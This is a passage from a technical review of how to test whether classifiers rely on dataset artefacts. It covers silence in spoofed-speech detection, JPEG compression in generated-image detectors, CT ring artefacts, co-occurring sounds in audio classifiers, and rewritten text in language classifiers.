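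A positive score means that this value of w is more common in genuine speech. A mixture can have several peaks, so the method also works if, for example, fakes have either less noise than usual or more. If the property is unrelated to the label, the EER should be about 50%.

The proportion of non-speech is a stronger cue than noise level on the original ASVspoof 2019 data, because its EER is lower (20.45% against 34.14%). Sahidullah and colleagues considered noise stronger because it put the mean scores of the two classes further apart. But the gap between means is a poor guide when the scores are not normally distributed, so the EER is the safer measure.

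Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each recording and, instead of training a classifier, compared the two classes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that don't overlap. Properties related to silence separated the classes well in both the training and evaluation parts of the 2019 data, but hardly at all in the evaluation part of ASVspoof 5. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 had trimmed the silence in the evaluation part but not in the training part. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training part to the 2019 training data therefore strengthened the link between silence and the label, so it is worth measuring each part of a dataset separately.

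These checks take little computing, but they can't show that a particular detector uses the property. They also can't show that the property is an artefact, since fair evidence predicts the label too.

### Data where the link is absent or reversed

A detector that relies on an artefact should do badly when the artefact stops predicting the label, and worse still when it predicts the wrong one. The removed-cue example shows by how much. The original model's score is 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, where x₁ is the signal, with mean y, and x₂ is the artefact, with mean 1.73y. Suppose that in new test data the artefact varies as much as before but has a mean of k × 1.73y. The original model's error is then

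Φ(−0.5 − 1.5k).

The model trained on treated data ignores the artefact, so its error does not depend on k.

| Link in the test data | k | Error of the original model | Error of the model trained on treated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | 2.28% | 15.87% |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 10.56% | 15.87% |
| Absent | 0 | 30.85% | 15.87% |
| Reversed | −1 | 84.13% | 15.87% |

When the artefact has no link to the class, the original model's error is about twice the 15.87% it had when the treatment set the artefact to zero, because the artefact still varies and the model adds that variation to its score as noise.

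The original model does worse than the retrained one only if the link is less than a third as strong as in training (k < 1/3). At half strength, the original model still does better, even though it relies heavily on the artefact. This explains why ASVspoof 2021, where silence is still a useful cue, is a poor test for this shortcut.

Unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation here than when only the test data is treated, because nearly all the artefact's values also occur in the training data and only their pairing with the label has changed.

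Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, trained a network on 20,000 photographs of faces to recognise whether a person was wearing glasses, after reducing the image quality of the photographs with glasses. Its error was 2% on new photographs when those with glasses again had lower quality, and 65% when those without glasses did.

Training penalised a second network for giving different predictions for photographs of the same person wearing glasses. Its error was 13% while the link between glasses and low quality held and 28% once the link was reversed. As in the calculation, the model that relied less on the artefact did worse in the first case and better in the second. When the penalty applied to pairs of copies of one photograph that differed only in quality, the error with the reversed link fell to 13%. Adding such copies without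 the penalty did not help, because they all showed glasses and had low quality, so the link remained.

Editing real recordings to reverse the link between a cue and the label can leave traces, as any treatment can. Sometimes an existing dataset already has the reversed link, so no editing is needed. For example, Elabid and Arar found that fakes in In-the-Wild tend to begin with more silence than genuine speech, but those recordings also differ from ASVspoof in many other ways.

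An experimenter could instead select genuine recordings with short silences and fakes with long ones from the same test set. This avoids editing the recordings but changes the mix of attacks. In ASVspoof 2019, the fakes with long silences would come mostly from voice conversion, which may be harder or easier to detect for other reasons. Selecting within each attack type and comparing the detector with one trained on trimmed speech would be better.

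### How the cue got into the data

Even a reversed link shows only that the cue is unreliable in some data. Rubio and colleagues try to say which cues a detector should use, with a causal graph. A mechanism, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis program, determines whether the recording is genuine. It also leaves two kinds of trace in the sound:

- **Intrinsic artefacts (Z)** come from synthesis itself, such as irregularities in the phase of the sound waves. Rubio and colleagues want detectors to use these, so despite the name they are legitimate evidence.
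- **Idiosyncratic artefacts (C_d)** come from choices in a particular production process, such as how much silence to leave or how loud to make the file.

Channel effects (C_i), such as telephone codecs, also shape the recording but do not depend on the mechanism.

In this framework, a detector has a shortcut if C_d is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation still depends on C_d when Z is held fixed. A property-only classifier can check the first condition. To check the second, Rubio and colleagues change C_d in the test recordings and see whether the detector's performance drops.

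All their detectors used XLS-R. Some were trained with RawBoost as the only augmentation, and others with a wider set that also included trimmed silence, room echo, background noise and simulated codecs. The table gives the weighted cost of errors when both classes in the 2019 test data received the treatment. A cost of 1 equals the cost of accepting everything or rejecting everything, whichever is lower. The costs after treatment are calculated from the published relative increases.

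| Training data and augmentation | Untreated | Below 2 kHz removed | Strong noise throughout | 4 s of silence at the start | 4 s of noise at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, RawBoost, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | 1.85 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2019, RawBoost | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 2019, wider set | 0.203 | 1.83 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, RawBoost | 0.006 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
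| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, wider set | 0.261 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that changes to non-speech had the largest effect. That is true only for the detector in the second row, and partly because its cost started so low. The last detector's cost rose by just as much in absolute terms, about 0.26, even though its training included trimmed recordings.

They also conclude that the wider augmentation made detectors independent of silence. For the detector in the third row, adding silence hardly changed the overall cost. But they also tested treated fakes alone, and subtracting the change in that test from the overall change gives the contribution of genuine speech. The added silence raised the cost by 0.10 because more fakes passed, and lowered it by 0.12 because fewer genuine recordings failed. These effects nearly cancelled out, but both are what we would expect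 if the detector still treated silence as a sign of human speech.

The last detector behaved differently. Its loss fell by 0.06 on fakes but rose by 0.31 on genuine speech. Silence made recordings look more fake, a shortcut the training data would not teach.

The evidence is much stronger for the detector in the second row. Nearly all its additional cost came from fakes that it accepted as genuine, as we would expect if it treated silence as a sign of genuine speech. On the 2021 data, where many genuine recordings have lost their opening silence, adding four seconds of silence to both classes reduced its cost by 20%. If the added silence had only been unfamiliar to the detector, it should have raised the cost in both years.

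### Did the added silence hide the speech?

The second condition is that the real evidence remains available to the detector. An edit can push speech out of the detector's input even if, as Rubio and colleagues argue, no later edit can undo the traces that synthesis left in the speech. Four seconds of added silence would nearly fill a 4.04-second input, leaving as little as 37.5 milliseconds of the original recording, less than a typical syllable.

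The costs make this extreme case unlikely for any of the five detectors. A detector that could not tell the classes apart would have a cost of at least 1 at any threshold. With added silence, the five detectors had costs between 0.10 and 0.52, so they must have received more than a sliver of speech. Some speech may still have been lost, for instance if the program cut the lengthened file at a random point, which might help explain why the last detector rejected so many genuine recordings. Reporting how many seconds of speech remained in each input would show whether this happened.

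Rubio and colleagues also assume that non-speech contains hardly any real evidence. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that SENet could detect the voice conversion attack A18 from silences alone. The share of silence hardly distinguishes A18 from genuine speech, so the sound of the silences or their position in the recording must have helped. Zhang and colleagues found in spectrograms that some text-to-speech systems produce pauses without the faint hiss of a real recording. Some voice conversion systems keep the breathing but lose small mouth noises, such as the sound of the lips touching.

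This is a bigger problem for trimming than for adding silence, because trimming removes any evidence the silence contained, while adding silence keeps the original pauses, provided they still fit in the detector's input.

### The sound of silence and its length

Müller and colleagues consider the sound of a recorded silence a legitimate cue, because it contains background noise and traces of the microphone that a speech generator is unlikely to imitate perfectly. They object only to the uneven lengths of silence and recommend distributing silence evenly between the classes.

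A detector may use both. Zhang and colleagues added different kinds of silence to the beginning and end of the fake recordings and left the genuine ones unchanged.

| Detector | Nothing added | Silence from genuine speech | Silence from fakes | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.14% | 23.05% | 2.65% | 2.90% |
| LCNN | 6.76% | 25.37% | 5.14% | 9.30% |
| AASIST | 1.59% | 15.88% | 10.13% | 12.59% |

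If only the length of the silence mattered, its source should make little difference. The source made a very large difference for SENet, so this network evidently responded to how the silence sounded. AASIST's EER rose considerably with every kind of silence, which is closer to what reliance on length would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the three kinds of silence differed in length.

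Müller and colleagues' distinction is reasonable, but a cue that really comes from synthesis may still be useless on other data. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced all silences with zeros in both the training and test data, keeping their length but removing their sound. On the 2019 evaluation data, SENet's EER rose from 1.14% to 3.44%. When they tested the 2019-trained networks on ASVspoof 2015, the same change lowered SENet's EER from 45.09% to 13.15% and hardly affected AASIST's. SENet had probably learned what silence sounds like in the output of particular generators.

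Whether a cue is an artefact also depends on what the classifier is for. Sahidullah and colleagues tested a speaker verification program, which decides whether two recordings are of the same person. Its EER was 0.11% when the matching pairs came from the same recording session and the non-matching pairs differed in gender and country. It rose to 2.63% when the matching pairs came from different sessions and the non-matching pairs shared gender and country. A difference in gender is good evidence that two speakers are different people, and a bank may not care whether its program uses it to reject impostors. It does matter to a researcher who wants to know how well the program recognises individual voices.

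Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen raise a similar question about images when they ask whether being grey is essential to being an elephant. They accept that the answer can depend on the circumstances.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the idea that a property should not matter. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the property had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the property if

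f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If the property is silence, the detector should give a recording the same score however long its pauses are. We can't check this directly because nobody can observe the same utterance with and without a pause, and trimming only approximates the version without the pause.

An indirect check is to compare the scores of inputs in the same class. If the label helps to cause the input, as when a recording's origin determines how it sounds, an invariant model's scores must be independent of the property within each class. Among fakes, for example, recordings with long silences should receive the same range of scores as those with short ones. In the removed-cue example, the correlation between score and artefact within a class is 0.866 for the original model and zero for the retrained one.

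Passing this check doesn't prove invariance. A failure may have another cause, such as the mix of attacks, so this comparison should also be made within one attack type.

Sahidullah and colleagues did something close to this check when they regressed detector scores on the property-only score ℓ, adjusting for speakers and attacks. The coefficients for the proportion of non-speech were as follows.

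| Detector | Genuine recordings | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 3.78 | −2.67 |
| AASIST with RawBoost | 3.89 | −1.49 |

Within each class, both detectors' scores depended on the amount of non-speech. Genuine recordings received higher scores when their amount of non-speech was more typical of genuine recordings, as reliance on this cue would predict, but fakes received lower scores. If the detectors simply treated non-speech as a sign of human speech, both coefficients should be positive, so the regression is weak evidence for that shortcut.

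Invariance can also discard useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model ignores any part of the input that depends on both the property and the label, even if that part is useful everywhere. The sound of a pause seems to be such a part, because it differs between human and synthetic speech but exists only if there is a pause. A detector completely invariant to silence would have to ignore this sound, which Müller and colleagues consider fair evidence.

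### Correlation and sensitivity to edits

An artefact might be defined as a feature that predicts the label even though changing the feature would not change the label. Eisenstein (2022) gives an example from restaurant reviews in *Informativeness and Invariance*. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't make the sentence any less positive.

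The opposite can also happen. Suppose that four kinds of sentence are equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| It was delicious | Positive |
| It was not delicious | Negative |
| It was disappointing | Negative |
| It was not disappointing | Positive |

"Not" occurs in half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, so a classifier that checked only for this word would have an error of 50%. Yet adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment. A property-only EER of 50% therefore doesn't show that a property is useless to a detector, because the detector may combine it with another property.

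Editing helps less in fake-speech detection, because no edit changes the true label. A fake is still a fake after someone trims it, or even erases every trace of synthesis, so asking whether an edit changes the label would make every cue look like an artefact. When the label causes the input, Eisenstein suggests asking instead whether a different label would have changed the input. For silence, this means asking whether the pauses would have been different if a machine had produced the sentence instead of a person.

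Zhang and colleagues found that speech from Tacotron 2 has much less silence than genuine speech in ASVspoof 2019, but about the same amount as genuine speech in another dataset, FAD. The synthesis method is the same, so the difference must come from how the two teams used it or prepared their data, which is what Rubio and colleagues mean by an idiosyncratic artefact. Pauses within sentences are harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues argue that text-to-speech systems have difficulty placing them as people do. If so, unnatural pauses would be evidence of synthesis itself.

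Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define a spurious cue without knowledge of the subject. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to decide, based on the intended use, whether a cue is spurious.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A property-only classifier does better than chance | The dataset links the property to the label | Whether the detector uses the property, and whether the link is fair |
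| Within one class and attack type, the detector's scores vary with the property | The detector may be using the property | Whether it uses something that tends to accompany the property |
| The original model does worse than one trained on treated data when the link is absent or reversed | The original model relied on a cue that is unreliable outside its training data | Which cue, if the new data differ in other ways |
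| The same synthesis method produces the property in one dataset but not in another | The property comes from the production process, not from synthesis itself | Whether a given detector relies on it |

The evidence is strong enough to call the length of the silence around ASVspoof 2019 speech an artefact, and the detectors that lose accuracy without this cue probably use it as a shortcut. But this doesn't extend to everything that trimming removes, because part of the lasting loss in accuracy may come from removing the sound of the silence, which can be a real trace of synthesis even when it identifies only a few generators.

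## The same test on images, medical scans, sounds and text

Collections of real and computer-generated images often contain an artefact much like the silence in ASVspoof 2019. Photographs usually come as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail, while researchers usually save generated images as PNG files, which discard nothing. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues found this difference in all six datasets they compared in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024). A detector trained on such data can learn to recognise JPEG compression instead of signs that an image was generated.

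### Generated images and JPEG compression

Grommelt and colleagues used GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with the output of eight image generators. They trained a ResNet-50 detector for each generator and tested it on all eight. Each detector was almost perfect on its own generator but often poor on the others. When the team compressed all the test images at JPEG quality 95, a mild setting, the average accuracy fell to 53.91%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all the errors were generated images that the detectors classified as photographs.

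To check whether compression had only destroyed the traces of synthesis, the team compressed only photographs, using portraits stored without JPEG compression. The detector trained on Midjourney images recognised 80.45% of these as photographs before compression, 94.84% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Photographs contain no traces of synthesis, so Grommelt and colleagues conclude that the detector used compression as a sign of a photograph. Another possibility is that it used fine detail as a sign of synthesis, and compression removed some of that detail from the portraits.

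They then retrained the detectors on photographs of quality 96, the most common setting in ImageNet, and on generated images that they had compressed at the same quality.

| JPEG quality of the test images | Accuracy, original training data | Accuracy, training data at quality 96 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% | 13.26 |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% | 8.75 |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% | 4.49 |

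Only the top row comes close to a matched cell, because the retrained detectors had no training images with much stronger compression. In that row, retraining recovered 13.26 points. The train-only cell is missing because the team did not test the retrained detectors on uncompressed images. The figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether compression destroyed the ranking of the images or only moved the scores of generated images past the threshold.

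In a further experiment, the team matched both compression and image size, using three generators whose images measure 512 × 512 pixels. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a newer type of network, although the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The lasting result is that detectors trained on the original data barely beat guessing on compressed generated images. The lower figure in each pair therefore almost certainly comes from uncompressed ones, so the comparison is roughly between the two cases in which training and test images were treated alike.

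That is surprising, because compression was linked to the label throughout GenImage and should have helped the original detectors everywhere. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that generators trained on JPEG photographs imitate the marks of compression. A detector may then learn to tell real compression from one generator's imitation of it, which helps little against another generator. Matching the sizes also exposed some false generalisation. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion had done very well on Wukong, whose images are the same size, but their accuracy there fell by about 7 points after the matching.

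Randomly compressing both classes during training is a common precaution, but it does not completely remove the artefact. The photographs end up compressed twice and the generated images once, and a second JPEG compression leaves its own marks.

### When compression seems to help

Some detectors aren't trained on labelled images, so they have only two cells, one for original test images and one for treated ones. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested one that passes each image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a compact code and then rebuilds it. Generated images tend to change less than photographs when rebuilt. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random photograph.

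On 1,500 GenImage pictures, compression at quality 50 appeared to improve detection, raising the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762. But only the photographs had started as JPEG files, so compression changed one class more than the other. When Zhou and Wang re-encoded all the images at quality 95 beforehand, compression raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.760, half the original gain.

The rest of the gain came from one generator, BigGAN, for which the AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. The overall figure is an average over seven generators, so BigGAN alone added 0.014, and the other six must have become slightly harder to detect on average. The halving is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard error of an AUROC of 0.74 on this many images is about 0.013, although using the same images throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Re-encoding is also an incomplete correction, because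 the photographs have still been compressed one more time than the generated images.

### Training on matched pairs

A more thorough remedy is to make the generated images from the real photographs. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate about 51,000 photographs with the same content, and added versions with an object replaced. Their detector, B-Free, averaged 96.3% accuracy over ten test sets, compared with 75.6% for the best of 15 earlier detectors. On a version of GenImage with compressed fakes, it reached 89.3%, compared with 79.0% for the next best detector.

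Those detectors differ in design as well as in training data. RINE, an existing detector, allows a cleaner comparison because the team retrained it on different datasets. Its accuracy was 65.0% and 75.7% after training on two commonly used datasets, and 83.2% after training on the matched pairs.

Part of the benefit is that the scores are better placed relative to the threshold. When the team trained a detector on fakes generated from written descriptions of the photographs, its AUROC was 0.935 but its accuracy was only 61.9%. Training on regenerated photographs with no replaced objects raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.947, but raised the accuracy to 81.4%. The first detector already ranked most images correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place for new data.

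A fake image rebuilt from a real photograph can match its content but still differ in fine detail. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, point out that the generator restores detail that JPEG compression had removed from the photograph, so the rebuilt image is richer in high frequencies. One detector flagged 93% of rebuilt images, but far fewer once the researchers masked the highest frequencies. They attribute most of that drop to the detector's use of those frequencies as a shortcut. However, they masked only the test images, and without a detector retrained on masked images, the drop could equally reflect the loss of useful evidence. To remove the difference, they copy the photograph's high frequencies into the rebuilt image before training, and they report a gain of 12.4 points on GenImage with compressed fakes.

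Training on matched pairs does not make a detector general, either. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on images rebuilt by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and another on images restored by SRGAN, an older kind of network that sharpens small pictures. The first did better on images from diffusion models, and the second did better on images from generators of the older kind. Neither could use compression or content as a shortcut, but each had learned the traces of the process used to make its training images.

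### The direction of the errors

Treating both test classes can hide which class a detector is biased towards, as it did with speech. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, show this by deliberately training one detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, and another on the reverse. When they compressed all the test images, both detectors lost accuracy in much the same way, but the first detector's scores shifted towards "real" for both classes and the second's shifted towards "fake". The scores of a third detector, trained with random compression of both classes, hardly changed.

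Ricker and colleagues therefore add the average score change of photographs to that of generated images, and call a detector biased if the sum is far from zero. They reason that lost evidence would push the scores of both classes towards the middle by similar amounts, but this need not happen. A detector might rely on genuine traces of synthesis and classify an image as real when there are none. Compression that erased the traces would then lower the scores of generated images but not those of photographs, and the detector would count as biased although it used no shortcut. Unfamiliar input can also shift the scores of both classes in the same direction. Retraining on compressed images would help to distinguish these cases, but the main experiment, on six published detectors, treated only the test images.

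With that reservation, B-Free was stable under mild and moderate JPEG compression on the main test set and less so on another, especially for generated images. Each of the six detectors was affected by at least one of the treatments, which included resizing, rotation and conversion to grey. As compression increased, the scores of one detector, AIDE, moved strongly towards "real", but its accuracy and AUROC on the main test set improved, so it would have done well in a conventional robustness test.

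Saving both classes as JPEG does not remove the problem if the settings differ. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which all the photographs share one quantisation table and all the generated images share another. A quantisation table is the list of numbers that controls how much detail JPEG discards. A program could sort the two classes perfectly from the file headers alone. One detector had an AUROC of 0.9961 on this collection, and nobody can say how much of that score was due to compression.

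### Medical scans with rings

Radiologists use the word artefact for any flaw in a scan, whether or not it predicts the label. In *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025), Cheung, Savine and colleagues studied rings, which appear in a CT image when some of the scanner's X-ray sensors read slightly too high or too low. The classifier had to identify which of 11 organs a scan showed. Rings are equally likely with every organ, so the classifier can't use them as a shortcut.

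To simulate them, the researchers calculated the sensor readings that would produce each image, changed every sensor's readings by up to 10%, and reconstructed the image. Reconstruction causes small errors of its own, so they also reconstructed each image from the unchanged readings and added only the difference between the two reconstructions to the original image.

They trained a ResNet-50 in each condition and measured all four cells. They did the same for noise and for a 90-degree rotation. The table gives error rates calculated from the published accuracies.

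| Treatment | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Recovered part | Lasting part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 0.0% | 61.3% | 9.4% | 0.1% | 61.2 | 0.1 |
| Noise | 0.0% | 47.7% | 19.0% | 0.1% | 47.6 | 0.1 |
| Rotation | 0.0% | 53.3% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 53.3 | 0.0 |

The model trained on original scans classified only 38.7% of the ringed ones correctly. Retraining with ringed scans restored almost all of the lost accuracy, so the rings had not hidden information needed for classification. This is a very clear example of a loss caused by unfamiliar input.

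Rotation gives the same pattern as the invented example of unfamiliar input, with both errors high when the training and test conditions differ and both low when they match. Turning an image changes where everything is, so training on either orientation prepares a classifier poorly for the other. The errors for rings and noise are lopsided, but that doesn't necessarily mean the classifier relies too much on a cue. As with the noisy ImageNet photographs, the treatment probably just made the images harder to recognise.

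The results in the matched cells are somewhat suspicious, because an accuracy that rounds to 100.0% on 17,778 test scans means fewer than ten mistakes on average, which is remarkably few for a medical task. If some test scans closely resemble training scans, the network may partly be recognising near-copies, and the lasting part could be larger for new patients.

Training on other kinds of damage helped only a little. A model trained on original, noisy and rotated scans classified 48.6% of the ringed scans correctly. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues had found the same with photographs in 2018. Large pretrained models have since reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Guillaro and colleagues note that CLIP, a network pretrained on images with their captions, has performed impressively on compressed, resized and cropped images. But three of the detectors that Ricker and colleagues tested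 take all their image features from CLIP, and all three got worse under strong compression.

Cheung and colleagues also tried a compromise for hospitals that have ringed scans but no labels for them. They trained the network on labelled original scans and unlabelled ringed ones, and penalised it for representing the two differently. Accuracy rose to 77.4% on ringed scans but fell to 94.4% on original scans. The method did not improve accuracy on rotated scans.

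### A treatment that improves the result

If the test data already contain a misleading artefact, removing it from the test data alone can reduce the error. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, trained networks to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin. Some of the photographs show a ruler, a dark corner or ink on the skin. The researchers split the data so that these features correlated with the diagnosis in opposite directions in the training and test sets. For rulers, for instance, the correlation was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing.

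An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.58. The same network scored above 0.72 when the researchers replaced everything around the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture. It had learned useful features of the lesions as well as the shortcut, and could use those features even against a background unlike any in its training data. Similarly, in the removed-cue example, setting the artefact to zero lowers the original model's error if the link is reversed. The two cells with treated training data are missing, so the benefit of training on treated images is unknown.

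They also found, less encouragingly, that the networks they had trained to resist these artefacts did better on other collections only where those collections contained similar artefacts.

### Everyday sounds

A classifier can learn a shortcut from sounds that often occur together. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built five pairs of datasets from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips. In one dataset of the first pair, every clip of applause also contained laughter, while clips of dogs, birds, cars and liquids did not. In the other, no clip contained laughter. The researchers chose existing clips instead of mixing sounds together, which avoids traces of editing, but the two datasets in a pair therefore contain different recordings.

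The design has all four cells if the dataset with the linked sound counts as original and the one without it as treated. The figures below are average errors, with half the weight on the target sound and half on all the other sounds combined.

| Target and linked sound | E(O,O) | E(O,T) | E(T,O) | E(T,T) | Recovered part | Lasting part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 5.7% | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 3.1 | 4.4 |
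| Dog, clock | 20.9% | 20.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 5.9 | −6.5 |
| Bird, wind | 11.1% | 28.7% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Car, male speech | 10.3% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Liquid, female speech | 15.3% | 42.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 25.0 | 1.8 |

Bolaños and colleagues compare the first two cells. The error rose significantly for four of the pairs when the linked sound was absent, and they conclude that those models had learned a shortcut. For dogs and clocks, the error did not change significantly (p = 0.433).

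The other two cells make the conclusion much stronger for some pairs than for others. The model trained on liquids with female speech had an error of 42.1% on clips without speech, compared with 17.1% for a model trained without speech, so it had evidently learned too little from the sound of the liquid. For birds, most of the loss is lasting, but the model trained without wind also had an error 8.3 points lower on windy clips than on windless ones, so the windless recordings may be harder. The intervals around each error extend 4 to 8 points either way, so recoveries of 3 to 6 points are weak evidence.

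For separate evidence, the researchers found the moments in the clips that most influenced each model's decision and had six audio-language models describe them. The descriptions mentioned laughter, male speech and speaking for three of the pairs, but didn't mention clocks for the dogs. For birds, they mentioned only a "continuous sound", which may have been the wind.

### Rewriting text

With text, the experimenter can remove a suspicious phrase, but the rest of the sentence has to change with it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They edited only the inputs to models they had already trained, so the procedure is a test-only treatment. It has four steps:

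1. A language model proposes patterns and writes each one as a small program, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the second sentence.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The small program confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the answer.

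A pattern counts as a shortcut if the rewriting significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. Nine of ten patterns counted as shortcuts for BERT, an older language model, and six did for RoBERTa, a successor with more pretraining. Removing word overlap between the sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by 15.0 points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9.

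The pattern most strongly associated with contradiction, of all ten, was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, but it failed the final test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models don't necessarily use strong associations in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because the drop they measured averaged 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect whether the models rely on it.

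The method also found no shortcuts in film reviews, where words such as "awful" predict the label because they express the opinion. The rewritten reviews had to keep the same opinion, so they presumably expressed it in other words. Shortcuts are harder to distinguish from real evidence in toxic comments. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. But an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic, and removing it may make the comment less toxic.

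No model was trained on rewritten text, so both cells with treated training data are missing. Some of the shifts may come from GPT-4o's style, which was absent from the classifiers' training data. An experimenter could test this by having GPT-4o rewrite the same sentences but keep the pattern.

Some of the missing evidence comes from test data in which a suspect pattern no longer predicts the label. On HANS, a test set designed to make word overlap misleading, BERT's accuracy was 52.4%. It rose to 65.0% when the researchers trained BERT alongside a simple model that used only the suspect patterns, which left BERT to learn the rest. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, scored 74.5% without this help. The extra pretraining did not always help, though. When each model was scored on the group of comments where it did worst, RoBERTa was 3.3 points less accurate than BERT at recognising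 toxicity.

### What varies between kinds of data

Whether an edit can change the correct label depends on the task. Adding rings to a scan doesn't change which organ it shows, but rewriting a sentence may change its meaning. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted rewrites by hand, they found that six had changed the correct answer, so a classifier would have been right to change its prediction in those cases.

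A treatment that is harmless for one task can remove information that another task needs. Ricker and colleagues point out that compression should not affect a program trained to recognise cows, because the cow remains visible. A detector of generated images has to use faint traces that compression can erase, so we should expect some lasting loss in performance even if the detector does not rely on a shortcut.

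Treating the training data also takes far more work in some fields than in others. A short program can compress a million images or add rings to every scan in a collection. Rewriting a training set of sentences with a language model takes several attempts per example and a check of each result. Selecting natural recordings requires no editing, but suitable clips are scarce. Bolaños and colleagues had 500 clips for each sound, which left 50 for testing.
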